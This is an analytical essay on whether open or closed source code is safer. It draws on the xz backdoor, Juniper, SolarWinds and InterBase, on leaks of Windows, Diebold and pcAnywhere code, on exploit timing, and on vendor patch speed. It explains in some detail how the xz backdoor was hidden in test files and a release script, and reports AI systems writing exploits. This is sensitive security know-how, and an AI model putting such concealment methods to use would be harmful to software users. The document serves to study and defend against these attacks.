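Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from public emails and code changes. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch, a harmless settings file for text editors. More harmless patches followed, and xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, began accepting them early in 2022.

From that April, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that patches took too long and that xz needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented to push Collin into sharing the maintainer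 role, because their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in data breaches.

By December 2022, Jia Tan could change the official code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases. That month Jia Tan also redirected the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to a page they controlled. An overworked maintainer would be glad to hand over these chores, and Collin had as little support as OpenSSL's developers before Heartbleed.

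Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified everything Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than program code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. Przymus and Durieux doubt that anyone could have distinguished this record from an enthusiastic volunteer's at the time. They expect language models to make such a record easier to build, and suggest crediting the tool for automated changes so that nobody earns trust for them.

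### Where the backdoor was hidden

Jia Tan split the backdoor into two parts and added the first to the public repository on 23 February 2024, disguised as test data. Developers test compression programs on damaged and unusual files, and xz's notes had long explained that many of these were made by hand and had no source code. A reviewer who opened one would have seen meaningless bytes. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), says the files are harmless without the code that triggers them, which was never in the repository.

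The trigger was in the release archive that Jia Tan published the next day. Makers of Linux systems often build a program from such an archive instead of the repository. The archive normally contains extra build scripts generated by a tool, so people expect the two to differ. Jia Tan altered one of these scripts to extract the hidden code from the test files and build it into the library. Someone who read every line of the repository's readable source code would not have found the trigger, but they might have caught a smaller piece of sabotage, a typo that Jia Tan slipped into a build check a few days later. The typo disabled a security feature called Landlock in xz. Cox thinks it was preparation for something other than the attack on OpenSSH.

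The altered script in the archive also checked the build environment, and inserted the backdoor only when xz was being built as a package for a Debian- or Red Hat-style system. An investigator who built xz in the ordinary way would have got a clean copy.

The finished backdoor would have let whoever held a particular secret key run any command on an affected server without logging in. Attackers without the key couldn't have used the backdoor even if they had known about it.

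### How Freund found it

Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, was running a pre-release version of Debian. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), shows that a rejected login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored version of xz was installed and 0.807 seconds after.

Freund described how he found the backdoor in a comment on the news site LWN, posted as andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*. He was timing small pieces of software and wanted the computer to be otherwise idle, but he saw OpenSSH using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed at once because the usernames were wrong. This differs from the common account that he noticed a slow login. A measuring tool traced the time to xz's library but didn't show which function was responsible. He then remembered an odd warning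 that a memory checker had given a few weeks earlier, during his automated tests of PostgreSQL. He wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences."

The backdoor was slow because it searched the computer's memory for the functions it was meant to replace. Freund would probably have seen nothing if he had done his timing on a stable version of Debian, or if Jia Tan had written a faster search. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) puts the discovery weeks before the code would have gone into the main Debian and Red Hat releases. Some test versions had already shipped with the backdoor, but Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

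The attack faced problems besides Freund's discovery. Red Hat's systems began showing memory errors on 4 March. Jia Tan published a decoy explanation, then quietly repaired the hidden files on 9 March. The service manager's developers were also removing its dependence on xz, for unrelated reasons, and merged that change on 5 March. The backdoor could not have reached OpenSSH by this route on systems that adopted the new version. Cox reports security researcher Kevin Beaumont's speculation that the attacker knew this change was coming and hurried. If so, the haste may have contributed to the mistakes that exposed the backdoor.

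### What openness did for each side

Because xz was open source, Jia Tan could gain access to the project without giving a real name, sitting an interview or breaking in. Openness also made it easier for Jia Tan to spot threats to the backdoor, because the memory errors and the plan to drop xz were public.

Raymond predicted that a backdoor in Apache would be unlikely to last four days. The xz backdoor lasted 33 days from its first release. Anyone could have compared the archive with the repository during that time and found the altered script, but it seems nobody did until Freund already suspected something.

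The public records were very useful once he did. Freund, who described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, first assumed that someone had broken into Debian. By comparing the archive with the repository, he could show that the problem came from xz itself, point to the added line, and name the account that had committed the test files and then defended the supposed fixes. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and posted his report the next day. By then, one colleague had extracted the hidden code, another had written a script to check whether a computer was affected, and Debian had withdrawn the bad version.

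His first clues came from watching a running program, which he could also have done with closed software. But he would then probably have had to report the unexplained processor use to the vendor and hope that somebody took it seriously.

Collin then had to check almost three years of Jia Tan's work, and published clean releases on 29 May. According to Przymus and Durieux, 322 people took part in the project after the discovery, but only five of them had been active in the weeks of the attack. OpenSSL had also gained most of its readers after a disaster.

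### InterBase, Juniper and SolarWinds

Closed products avoid the risk of an unknown volunteer, but three of them still shipped backdoors for much longer than xz did.

Borland's InterBase is the mildest case, because nobody seems to have meant any harm. Its backdoor came to light five months after Borland opened the code. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-01 Interbase Server Contains Compiled-in Back Door Account* (2001) says that Borland's maintainers put in the secret account. InterBase's original creator, Jim Starkey, said they added it so that one part of the database could communicate with another that needed a password, according to Shankland (2001), in *Science and Engineering News*. The username was "politically" and the password "correct". Anyone who knew them could change any database on the server. InterBase's customers included Boeing and the Boston Stock Exchange.

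A programmer on Firebird, an outside project based on InterBase, found the backdoor. Borland then released repaired binaries without showing CERT/CC what it had changed. In *Politically Correct Backdoor*, Starkey (2001) argued that people should treat those binaries as suspect until Borland published the changes or let a reputable third party inspect them.

The sabotage at Juniper Networks was much harder to see. Juniper's ScreenOS software ran devices that encrypt traffic between offices. In 2008 the company had adopted a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. The generator relies on a fixed number, which can be chosen in a way that lets whoever chose it predict the generator's output and decrypt the traffic. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) worked out from the binaries that by August 2012 somebody had got into Juniper's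 source code and replaced the company's number with another. By April 2013 somebody had also added a password that gave full control of the device.

Outside testing could not have revealed the changed number, because the output looked just as random as before. In October 2013, after press reports that the NSA had weakened the generator, Juniper assured customers that it used its own number. By then, Juniper had been shipping products with the intruder's number for more than a year.

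Juniper discovered both changes in an internal code review and announced them in December 2015. Its first fix only restored its old number. It committed to removing the generator only after press coverage of the outsiders' analysis. Checkoway and colleagues examined dozens of versions of the binary and bought a device to test the attack on, so outsiders could investigate this closed product quite thoroughly once they knew there was something to find. They could not find out how the intruder got in, and Juniper would not disclose it.

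Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, that the intruders belonged to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The report, carried by The Star as *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers and US role* (2021), lists telecommunications companies and US military agencies among the customers potentially exposed.

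In a public project, anyone following the code would have seen that number change and could have asked why. But Juniper's own programmers could presumably see it too, and the company took more than three years to notice.

Intruders at SolarWinds put a backdoor into Orion, a product that large companies and US government agencies use to manage their networks. They entered the company's development systems in September 2019 and spent weeks testing whether they could add code to Orion without alerting its programmers (Krebs on Security, 2021). An October release carried their harmless test code to customers. From February 2020, their tool inserted the backdoor while the company's automated system was building the product. SolarWinds says the malicious code went only into these builds, so a programmer who reviewed the source would not have found it, just as a reader of xz's repository would not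 have found the trigger.

The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, before the company knew it was there. The security company FireEye told SolarWinds about it on 12 December, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*. SolarWinds later shared the affected private code with outside security professionals, so a closed vendor can choose to get some of the help that Freund got.

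| Product | Code at the time | How the backdoor got in | Time undetected | How it was discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz | Open | A trusted maintainer hid it in test files and a release archive | 33 days | An outsider investigated odd processor use |
| InterBase | Closed until July 2000 | Borland's staff built in a secret account | 6 years or more | An outside programmer found it after the code was opened |
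| ScreenOS, changed number | Closed | An intruder altered the source code | At least 3 years 4 months | Juniper reviewed its code |
| ScreenOS, password | Closed | An intruder altered the source code | At least 2 years 8 months | Juniper reviewed its code |
| SolarWinds Orion | Closed | Intruders altered the product during the build | Almost 10 months | FireEye alerted the company |

Detection times were shorter for open code, but Freund found the xz backdoor after 33 days largely because of coincidences. Without them, it might have stayed in stable Linux systems for years.

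### Testing the reviewers

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers of open code would notice sabotage. They sent Linux kernel developers a few small patches under false names. Each patch appeared to fix a minor bug but was meant to supply the missing conditions for a vulnerability. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" and said they warned the reviewers before anyone could add the flaws to the kernel.

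Their paper described three such patches, far too few to measure how often sabotage succeeds. Even if all three had fooled the reviewers, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 100%. Kernel developers who later examined the submissions disputed the result, saying reviewers had rejected or ignored every patch that was actually harmful.

Many people also objected that Wu and Lu had experimented on reviewers, some of them volunteers, without their consent and wasted their time. In April 2021 the kernel's maintainers stopped accepting contributions from the university and began rechecking its earlier ones. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew the paper. They could have asked the project's leaders for permission first, though reviewers who hear that a test is coming will probably read more carefully.

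The experiment used strangers' patches, which reviewers have reason to distrust, but Jia Tan was a maintainer by the time of the attack, and the malicious files looked like routine test data. PostgreSQL's developers discussed the same danger on the day Freund published his report. One pointed out that everyone who can change PostgreSQL's official code is a known individual, but Freund doubted that all of them would catch something hidden in the test files of a large change. Gustafsson (2024), in *Re: Security lessons from liblzma*, suggested publishing instructions for regenerating any test data that people can't read, so that reviewers can inspect the instructions instead. He thought this would make hiding something harder, though still possible.

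### Publishing accounts and build systems

Attackers can take over a maintainer's account instead of spending two years earning the maintainer's trust. Programmers download open-source packages from public registries, and whoever controls a package's publishing account can publish a new version. The Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 and the Miasma attack of June 2026 used malicious packages that copied themselves. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, writes that these attacks targeted maintainers' accounts and the systems that release code, and did not depend on vulnerabilities in particular packages. It cites an estimate by the security company Palo Alto Networks that recent incidents of this kind affected tens of thousands of repositories.

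Companies that keep their own code private are exposed too, because their programmers use the same open-source packages. In April 2026 an attack on the Axios package affected a developer tool at OpenAI. According to the Atlantic Council, the attackers could then have misused the certificate that shows Mac users that a program comes from OpenAI.

In the registry attacks, as with xz and SolarWinds, users could install code that differed from the source a reviewer would have read. A partial remedy is to build the program a second time on a separate machine and compare the results. This might well have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, since the second machine would have produced a copy of Orion without it. The comparison would have missed the xz backdoor if both machines had started from the same bad archive, so somebody also has to compare the archive with the repository. Arch Linux began building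 xz straight from the repository on the day Freund disclosed the backdoor.

Outsiders can make these comparisons for open software, but only the company or an auditor it admits can make them for closed software. The company can, however, arrange for someone to make them for every release, whereas an open project may depend on somebody choosing to.

### Why these cases give no rate

The known cases can't show what share of open and closed programs contain a backdoor, or how long one usually lasts. Like vulnerability counts, the number of known cases depends on how many backdoors people find and how many of those the owners announce. Juniper announced its backdoors, but another company could have removed similar ones in a routine update, and few outsiders would have known what to look for.

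The average time to discovery also leaves out backdoors that nobody has found yet. The comparison would change considerably if it included one secret password that had gone unnoticed in a closed product for 20 years, or one better-written version of Jia Tan's code in an open library.

The table also covers only four products, and outsiders were the first to notice the backdoor in three of them. If these were a random sample, the true share could still be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The sample is far from random, because these cases are famous partly for being so unusual. Cox is careful to call xz the first serious "known" attack of its kind on widely used open-source software.

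## What attackers gained when closed code leaked

The intruders at Juniper and SolarWinds changed private code. Other intruders only copy it, and sometimes a company publishes its own code by mistake. Such leaks are the closest thing to an experiment on whether hiding source code protects it, because attackers can suddenly read the code but few honest outsiders do. In Anderson's model, attackers should then find flaws λ times as fast as before, and the owner's staff have to bring that rate back down with little outside help.

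Honest outsiders avoid leaked code partly because of the law. When parts of Windows leaked in 2004, Microsoft (2004) wrote to people who had downloaded the code, telling them this was illegal. Unlike a criminal, a researcher who hopes to publish a finding has to take such a letter seriously.

A leak may have helped attackers if people find new flaws by reading the leaked code, attackers exploit the product more often than before, or the vendor takes emergency action. All three signs are easy to miss or misread. A vendor may act out of fear alone. An attacker who finds a flaw in stolen code and uses it against a few chosen targets leaves no public record. Even when investigators catch the attack, they can rarely tell how the attacker found the flaw.

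Changes in the rate of exploitation are also hard to detect. Suppose attackers use an average of one previously unknown flaw in a product each year, and a leak triples that rate. There is still a 20% chance that they use at most one in the following year. If the leak makes no difference, there is an 8% chance that they use three or more.

### Diebold's voting machines

In 2003 the source code of Diebold's AccuVote-TS voting machine appeared on the internet. Diebold's voting systems were in use in 37 US states. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) examined a version of the code from April 2002. It found that voters could make their own copies of the smartcard that unlocks a ballot, and so vote many times without leaving a trace. The machines also didn't check the identity of the computer they sent results to.

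Diebold's programmers had written an encryption key into the code and left it unchanged since at least 1998, so anyone who got the code also got the key. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an enemy should be able to steal a secure military system "without causing trouble", as Hoepman and Jacobs quote him. The usual modern version of his rule, which Diebold broke, is that only the keys need to stay secret.

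It isn't clear how much the source code helped. Kohno and colleagues say that outsiders could have discovered and carried out even the most serious of their outsider attacks without it. But they made this judgement after reading the code, which makes flaws look easier to find. Researchers who later examined the machines' hardware and compiled software lent the claim some support when they found that attackers could abuse the update mechanism to replace the voting program.

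The leak clearly helped defenders. Maryland hired two firms to review the machines, and Ohio hired a third. The firms confirmed that many of the problems remained in newer versions, and one firm's testers carried out several of the attacks in a mock election. Diebold reportedly introduced a process for controlling changes to its code.

Nobody seems to have traced an attack on a real election to the leak, but the machines kept no paper record, so an attack might have left no evidence. The case is also a poor test of obscurity alone, because academics and state governments acted as friendly readers of the code, as Firebird's programmers did for InterBase.

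### Windows in 2004 and 2020

Parts of the source code for Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 appeared online on 12 February 2004. Within three days, an anonymous programmer had disclosed a flaw in Internet Explorer 5 that let a malicious image run an attacker's code. The programmer said they had found it by reading the leaked source, according to eWEEK's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web*. This is the clearest public case of a leak leading to a new way to attack people.

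Microsoft had already found the flaw internally and fixed it in the newest release, Internet Explorer 6 Service Pack 1, but had not patched older versions. Secrecy was therefore protecting customers from a flaw that Microsoft could have fixed. The programmer thought Internet Explorer 6 was safe, but in a later security bulletin Microsoft rated the flaw critical in the original Internet Explorer 6 too.

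Microsoft heard of the report on 16 February, according to *Microsoft Internet Explorer contains an integer overflow* (Dougherty, 2004). The patch for older versions came out on 30 July, 166 days after the flaw became public. It was part of an unscheduled update that fixed three flaws. Attackers were already using one of the other two, according to eWEEK's *Unscheduled Security Update Fixes Critical IE Flaws*. Some attackers may have quietly used the flaw from the leak. Others probably didn't need it because they already had enough ways into old browsers.

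We can't fairly estimate λ from this case, because that would require comparing the number of flaws found per hour of searching before and after the leak, and nobody recorded the hours. Internet Explorer 5 had been available for almost five years and the source code for only three days, but comparing those periods would be misleading. The programmer wasn't looking for that particular flaw and would have accepted any other, and outsiders had been finding flaws in Internet Explorer without the source throughout those years.

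People can still search the Windows 2000 code that leaked in 2004. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*, a guest post by the AI agent Twinkle (2026) on its owner's blog, reports 45 findings in that code, matched against 24 CVEs published between 1999 and 2025. Microsoft took 6 to 25 years to patch four of the bugs. The post's first example is a file-system flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2025 and that CISA listed as exploited within days. If this flaw was in the leaked copy, as the post implies, attackers could have read the faulty code for 21 years before the patch.

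That doesn't mean they found it there. An agent that can look up published flaws has a much easier job than an attacker had in 2004, and nobody seems to have checked its findings independently. The post also mentions a researcher who found other Windows flaws by reading leaked source from a different Microsoft package, the Windows Research Kernel, so old leaks can still lead to new discoveries.

On 24 September 2020, the source code for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 appeared on file-sharing sites. Palo Alto Networks' *Windows XP, Server 2003 Source Code Leak Leaves IoT, OT Devices Vulnerable* warned that more hackers could now find flaws that Microsoft would not fix, because it had ended support for both systems years earlier. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for such devices. No wave of attacks seems to have followed the leak.

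One reason may be that the code was never very secret. Palo Alto Networks thinks it may already have circulated privately, and Kovacs in SecurityWeek points out that Microsoft had shown Windows source code to many outside organisations. Attackers also had little need for new flaws in XP. Each time Microsoft patched code that newer versions of Windows shared with XP, it showed attackers a flaw that would probably stay unpatched on XP machines.

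### Symantec pcAnywhere

Symantec's pcAnywhere let people control a computer remotely. Intruders stole its source code and that of several Norton security products in 2006. *Symantec pcAnywhere Remote Attack Code Surfaces* (Schwartz, 2012) reports that Symantec realised this only in January 2012, when a group called the Lords of Dharmaraja posted a piece of Norton code. Symantec says the hackers asked for $50,000 to keep the code private. It refused to pay, and the hacking collective Anonymous released the pcAnywhere source code.

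Symantec first told customers that the stolen code was too old to put them at risk. After investigating further, it advised them to disable pcAnywhere unless they vitally needed it (Rashid 2012, *Symantec Warns pcAnywhere Users to Disable Tool Due to Source Code Theft*). In a statement quoted by Space Daily (2012), Symantec said that people with the source code had "an increased ability to identify vulnerabilities and build new exploits".

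The company still thought its antivirus products were safe because their current versions contained little or none of the stolen code. But an anonymous reviewer of the leaked files found that a surprising amount of pcAnywhere's core code was about ten years old. A leak therefore does more harm to a product whose owner seldom rewrites it.

Companies rarely tell customers to stop using a product, so Symantec must have been seriously worried when it advised them to disable pcAnywhere. But the warning isn't evidence that anyone had found a flaw by reading the stolen code. Within about a week, Symantec had patched the flaws it knew of and dropped the advice, according to CDRinfo's *Symantec Gives pcAnywhere All-clear* (2012).

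In mid-February, the security researcher Johnathan Norman published a way to crash even fully patched copies of pcAnywhere. The security company Rapid7 estimated that about 140,000 systems might be vulnerable to it, according to InvestorPlace's *Symantec Still Struggling with pcAnywhere Vulnerabilities*. Norman had not used the leaked code, because he thought having it could get him into legal trouble with Symantec. He found several new flaws while studying one that another researcher had recently reported.

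His discoveries may have resulted from the leak's publicity rather than from the leaked code. Publicity can draw people to a product whether or not they read its source, as happened with OpenSSL after Heartbleed. A rise in published flaws after a leak can therefore overstate how much the code helped.

The six years before 2012 may have been more dangerous for customers, because whoever had the code could search it for flaws while Symantec had no particular reason to hurry. No public record shows whether anyone searched it.

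### Keys, notes and lists of unfixed flaws

The SolarWinds intruders also got into Microsoft. Microsoft (2020) found that they had used an internal account that could view source code but not change it. According to Redmond Magazine's *Solorigate Attackers Saw Microsoft Code* (2021), they looked at small parts of the code for the email server Exchange and the cloud products Azure and Intune. They were searching for secrets, such as passwords and keys, but Microsoft says the code contained none. In its final report, Microsoft (2021) said it had found no evidence of access to customer data or to the systems that run its services.

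Microsoft also said that it does not rely on keeping source code secret and that its threat models assume attackers know the code. This applies Kerckhoffs's rule to a whole company, though outsiders have only Microsoft's word for it. The intruders' behaviour is more informative, because they were a skilled group, which Microsoft believed was working for a government, and they used their access to look for credentials. A stolen password may work immediately, while even an expert may need weeks to find a useful flaw in source code.

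About two weeks after Microsoft said which code the SolarWinds intruders had viewed, including some of Exchange's, it announced that attackers were using four previously unknown flaws in Exchange. Microsoft attributed these attacks to a different group and said they had no connection with the SolarWinds intruders, although the timing might suggest that the viewed code had helped the attackers.

LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, did much worse. In August 2022 an intruder took source code and technical information from its development systems. LastPass at first told customers they did not need to do anything. The intruder then used the stolen information to target an employee who had access to the keys for the company's backups, and copied customers' encrypted password vaults. No flaw in the password manager's code is known to have played a part. The intruder relied on information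 about how LastPass worked as an organisation, including where it kept its backups and how staff reached them. A detailed security design would also contain that kind of information.

Some leaks include information about flaws the vendor has not yet fixed. In October 2025 F5, whose BIG-IP devices manage and protect network traffic for large organisations, announced that a government-backed group had had long-term access to its systems. The group had taken some of BIG-IP's source code, information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed or fixed, and configuration details belonging to a small share of customers. F5 had learned of the intrusion in August, and it released patches for dozens of flaws with the announcement. CISA ordered US agencies to install the most important patches within a week.

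Source code helps an attacker find flaws faster, but an attacker with a list of unfixed flaws doesn't need to search for them. F5 said that none of the undisclosed flaws it knew of was critical and that it knew of no attacks using them. We can't tell how much of the urgency came from the stolen code and how much from the notes on unfixed flaws. But an organisation that keeps its code and these notes in the same place can lose both in one intrusion.

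The Windows XP leak contained a less serious example. In the leaked files, one Windows expert found keys that Microsoft had used to sign certificates for users of NetMeeting, an old conferencing program, according to DSOGaming's *Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 OS source code has allegedly leaked*. Hardly anyone could still have been using NetMeeting by 2020, but the same mistake in a current product might let an attacker pose as a trusted user.

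In March 2026, Anthropic released a version of its programming tool Claude Code with a file that let anyone reconstruct the tool's source, about half a million lines. Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake and said that no customer data or credentials were exposed. Customers already had the code on their computers in a compressed form that a patient reader could follow, so λ was probably low before the leak. The leak did not include the AI models, which stay on servers. Competitors may have gained more than attackers, since they could read the names, structure and unfinished features.

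In these cases, the clearest harm to customers came from information stored near the code. The Internet Explorer flaw was the only new one firmly traced to leaked code within days. This may be partly because victims can see signs that a stolen key has been used, but can't distinguish a flaw found through stolen code from any other zero-day.

### Attacks on flaws that are already public

The leaks don't give a value for λ, so it has to come from other evidence. The largest relevant study is by Sam Ransbotham of Boston College. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reports that he analysed 400 million alerts generated over two years by intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. He matched the alerts to published vulnerabilities and classified each affected product as open or closed.

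Attackers tried to exploit flaws in open software about three days sooner than flaws in closed software, and the attempts reached a "penetration rate" about 50% higher. This seems to mean that the attempts spread to more clients, not that more of the attempts succeeded. Three days can matter a great deal, since that is all the time CISA now gives US agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws.

Ransbotham's *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* accepts that many readers may remove flaws from open software before its release, but its data cover only the flaws that remain and are later published. Once a flaw is published, an attacker no longer has to find it and only has to work out how to use it, so the study does not measure how much longer it takes to find a flaw without the source.

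The way the systems detect attacks could also produce some of the difference. They often rely on signatures, which are patterns that identify a particular attack. If security companies can write better signatures for open software because they can read its code, their systems will record more attacks on it even when attackers treat both kinds of software alike. Ransbotham found that attacks came sooner and spread further when a signature was available, and he suggests that attackers study signatures to learn about the flaws. He also found that attackers were more likely to exploit highly complex flaws, which is odd if they mainly choose flaws that are easy to understand.

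Patches reduce the advantage of closed code further, because attackers can compare the old binary with the new. In 2008 David Brumley and three colleagues built a system that automated much of this. Given patches for five Microsoft programs, it produced attack inputs for the unpatched versions, usually within minutes.

AI systems can now do more of the work of writing exploits. The Atlantic Council reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, at an estimated cost of about $2,000 each. That estimate covers both open-source Firefox and closed-source Windows. If the costs were similar, access to source code made little difference to turning a known flaw into an exploit.

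The evidence is thin, because Anthropic was reporting on its own model and the Atlantic Council gives neither separate costs nor a failure rate. Windows is also easier to analyse than many closed programs, because Microsoft publishes the names of many of its internal functions. Still, the evidence is consistent with Dustin Childs's view that attackers do better by studying patches than by searching closed software for new flaws. Once a patch is out, closed code probably delays a capable attacker by hours or days.

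### Finding unknown flaws without the source

Hoepman and Jacobs argue that reverse-engineering tools let attackers find flaws in closed software "relatively quickly", but they give no times. Norman found flaws in pcAnywhere without the source, and Codenomicon found Heartbleed with a tool that tested programs from outside. These cases show that people can find flaws without reading the source, but to calculate λ we would also need to know how long the same people would have taken with it.

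λ surely depends on the flaw. It may be about 1 for the document server's missing permission check, and must be much higher for the Windows flaw that involved six source files. This variation makes a leak more dangerous for a program that outsiders have already tested well, because their testing mostly removes the flaws that are easy to find from outside.

Suppose that a closed program has 100 flaws, each of which takes an average of 1,000 hours to find with the source. Without the source, half of them take just as long and the other half take 20 times as long. If the code leaks on the day of release, attackers find flaws about 1.9 times as fast as they would without the source. Now suppose that before the leak, outsiders test the program for 3,000 hours without the source, and the owner fixes everything they find. About 2 of the easy flaws and 43 of the hard ones remain. An attacker now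 needs about 215 hours to find a flaw without the source, but only 22 with it. The fixes alone have increased the speedup from a leak from 1.9 times to almost ten times.

An owner can avoid much of this danger by having staff search the source, since they can find both kinds of flaw. Without such a search, if outsiders find few flaws over many years, it may only be because the remaining flaws are hard to see from outside.

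Ahmad's benchmark result, a gain of about 20% from having the source, gives a rough value of λ for AI systems. If a system finds flaws at random and at a steady rate, it finds a share of 1 − e^(−x) without the source, where x is the effort it spends. With the source and the same effort, it finds a share of 1 − e^(−λx). Ahmad doesn't give these shares, so the first column of the table shows three possibilities.

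| Found without the source | Found with the source | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 96% | 2.0 |

All three values are low enough that a fairly modest increase in outside testing would justify opening the code in the earlier example. But benchmark programs are small, and their developers plant flaws that somebody can find. A large commercial product may contain many more flaws like the one in Windows.

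Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also work on real closed software. It reconstructs plausible source code from a compiled program, searches that code for flaws, and checks them against the original program. They say it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that would let an attacker take control of a phone or remotely crash a server. This kind of work used to need scarce specialists. The report doesn't compare the effort involved with that of searching the real source code, so it supports the claim that closed programs are becoming easier to search but doesn't show that λ has fallen.

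A closed-source company could easily make the comparison by running the same AI system on its source code and on the compiled program, spending the same amount on each, and counting the real flaws found. Microsoft could do this with Windows now. A company deciding whether to publish its code could then use a λ measured on its own product.

### What obscurity still buys

Even if λ stays the same, faster searches shorten the delay that secrecy provides. Suppose an expert needs 10 hours to find a flaw with the source and 100 hours without it, so secrecy delays the attack by 90 hours. If AI makes both searches 100 times as fast, λ is still 10, but the delay is only 54 minutes. An owner who planned to use those 90 hours for repairs now has to make the repairs much faster or have them done already.

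The delay is probably shrinking most for programs that companies ship to customers, because attackers can give the binary to an AI system and let it work undisturbed. AI also makes hosted services easier to probe, but the owner can still keep attackers from getting the program itself. None of the 2026 results described here measures how much AI helps against a well-monitored service whose code attackers have never seen.

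Secrecy can also end suddenly. An owner with a 5% chance of losing its code each year has a 40% chance of losing it within ten years. Obscurity therefore helps most when an owner uses it to delay attacks on a hosted system while staff fix the flaws, and keeps keys and lists of unfixed flaws well away from the code. Symantec had none of these advantages in 2012. It had shipped its program to customers, left much of the code unchanged for ten years and taken six years to notice that the code had been stolen.

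## Who repairs flaws faster

Secrecy only gives an owner time to repair flaws, so its value depends on how quickly the owner repairs them. Older studies mostly found that open-source projects were quicker, but researchers measure repair time in several ways, and the result can depend on which measure they choose.

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to the software's maker on 1 March. The flaw becomes public on 1 April, the maker releases a patch on 10 April, and a customer installs it on 10 May. The 40 days from report to patch show how fast the maker works. During the nine days from publication to patch, any attacker could read about the flaw but no customer could install a fix. The 30 days from patch to installation depend mostly on the customer and on whether updates install themselves.

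A study could give any of these numbers as the repair time. The time from publication to patch is the easiest for outsiders to measure, but it makes secretive vendors look faster than they are. A company that keeps a reported flaw secret for a year, then publishes the flaw and the patch together, has a measured repair time of zero days.

### What publicity does

Vendors patch a flaw faster once it is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from the security website SecurityFocus and CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

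The Purdue researchers also found that flaws in open-source software were repaired faster, but by less than five days in their full data. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that publishing the flaw speeds up repairs much more than publishing the code does.

Open projects can also be slow. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, examined 131 flaws in five open-source programs and found an average delay of 52 days between a flaw's publication and its patch. Averages for individual programs ranged from 9 days for ProFTPD, a file-transfer server, to 73 days for Squid, which stores copies of web pages. Developers patched 43% of the flaws within a week but took more than 30 days to patch a third of them. For some flaws, Huang and colleagues used the date of the bug report as the date of publication, so their average mixes the time from report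 to patch with the time from publication to patch.

Some of the delay arose because the flaws were hard to fix. Huang and colleagues found bug reports for 21 of the flaws, nine of which took two to six attempts to patch correctly. One ProFTPD flaw needed five attempts over 96 days. Huang and colleagues expected closed programs to have similar problems but couldn't check without detailed bug reports and the source code of the patches.

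### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. It gives the maker 90 days to release a fix, plus 14 more if the maker promises to release it within those 14 days. Then it publishes the details, whether or not a patch exists.

The table's averages for 2019–2021 come from Schoen (2022), a member of Google Project Zero. For 2026, the team's *Reporting Transparency* lists each flaw separately but gives no averages, so the table shows the means of the figures listed as of 3 November.

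| Vendor | Flaws fixed, 2019–2021 | Average days | Flaws reported and fixed in 2026 | Average days | Still unfixed on 3 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 5 | 21 | 0 |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 9 | 48 | 0 |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 11 | 52 | 33 |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 10 | 73 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 5 | 36 | 0 |

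Linux was by far the fastest in the earlier period. In 2026 Microsoft had a lower average than Linux, but that average covers only two flaws, which Microsoft fixed in 8 and 19 days. The 12 Microsoft flaws in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* took an average of 90 days to fix. Microsoft may have become faster, or the two flaws in 2026 may have been urgent or easy to fix. Apple's average for 2026 will probably rise, since 14 of its flaws had already gone unfixed for at least 68 days.

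Schoen warns that the samples are small and that the team's researchers choose their own targets. Google Project Zero (2019) understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so a less famous researcher might wait longer for a fix.

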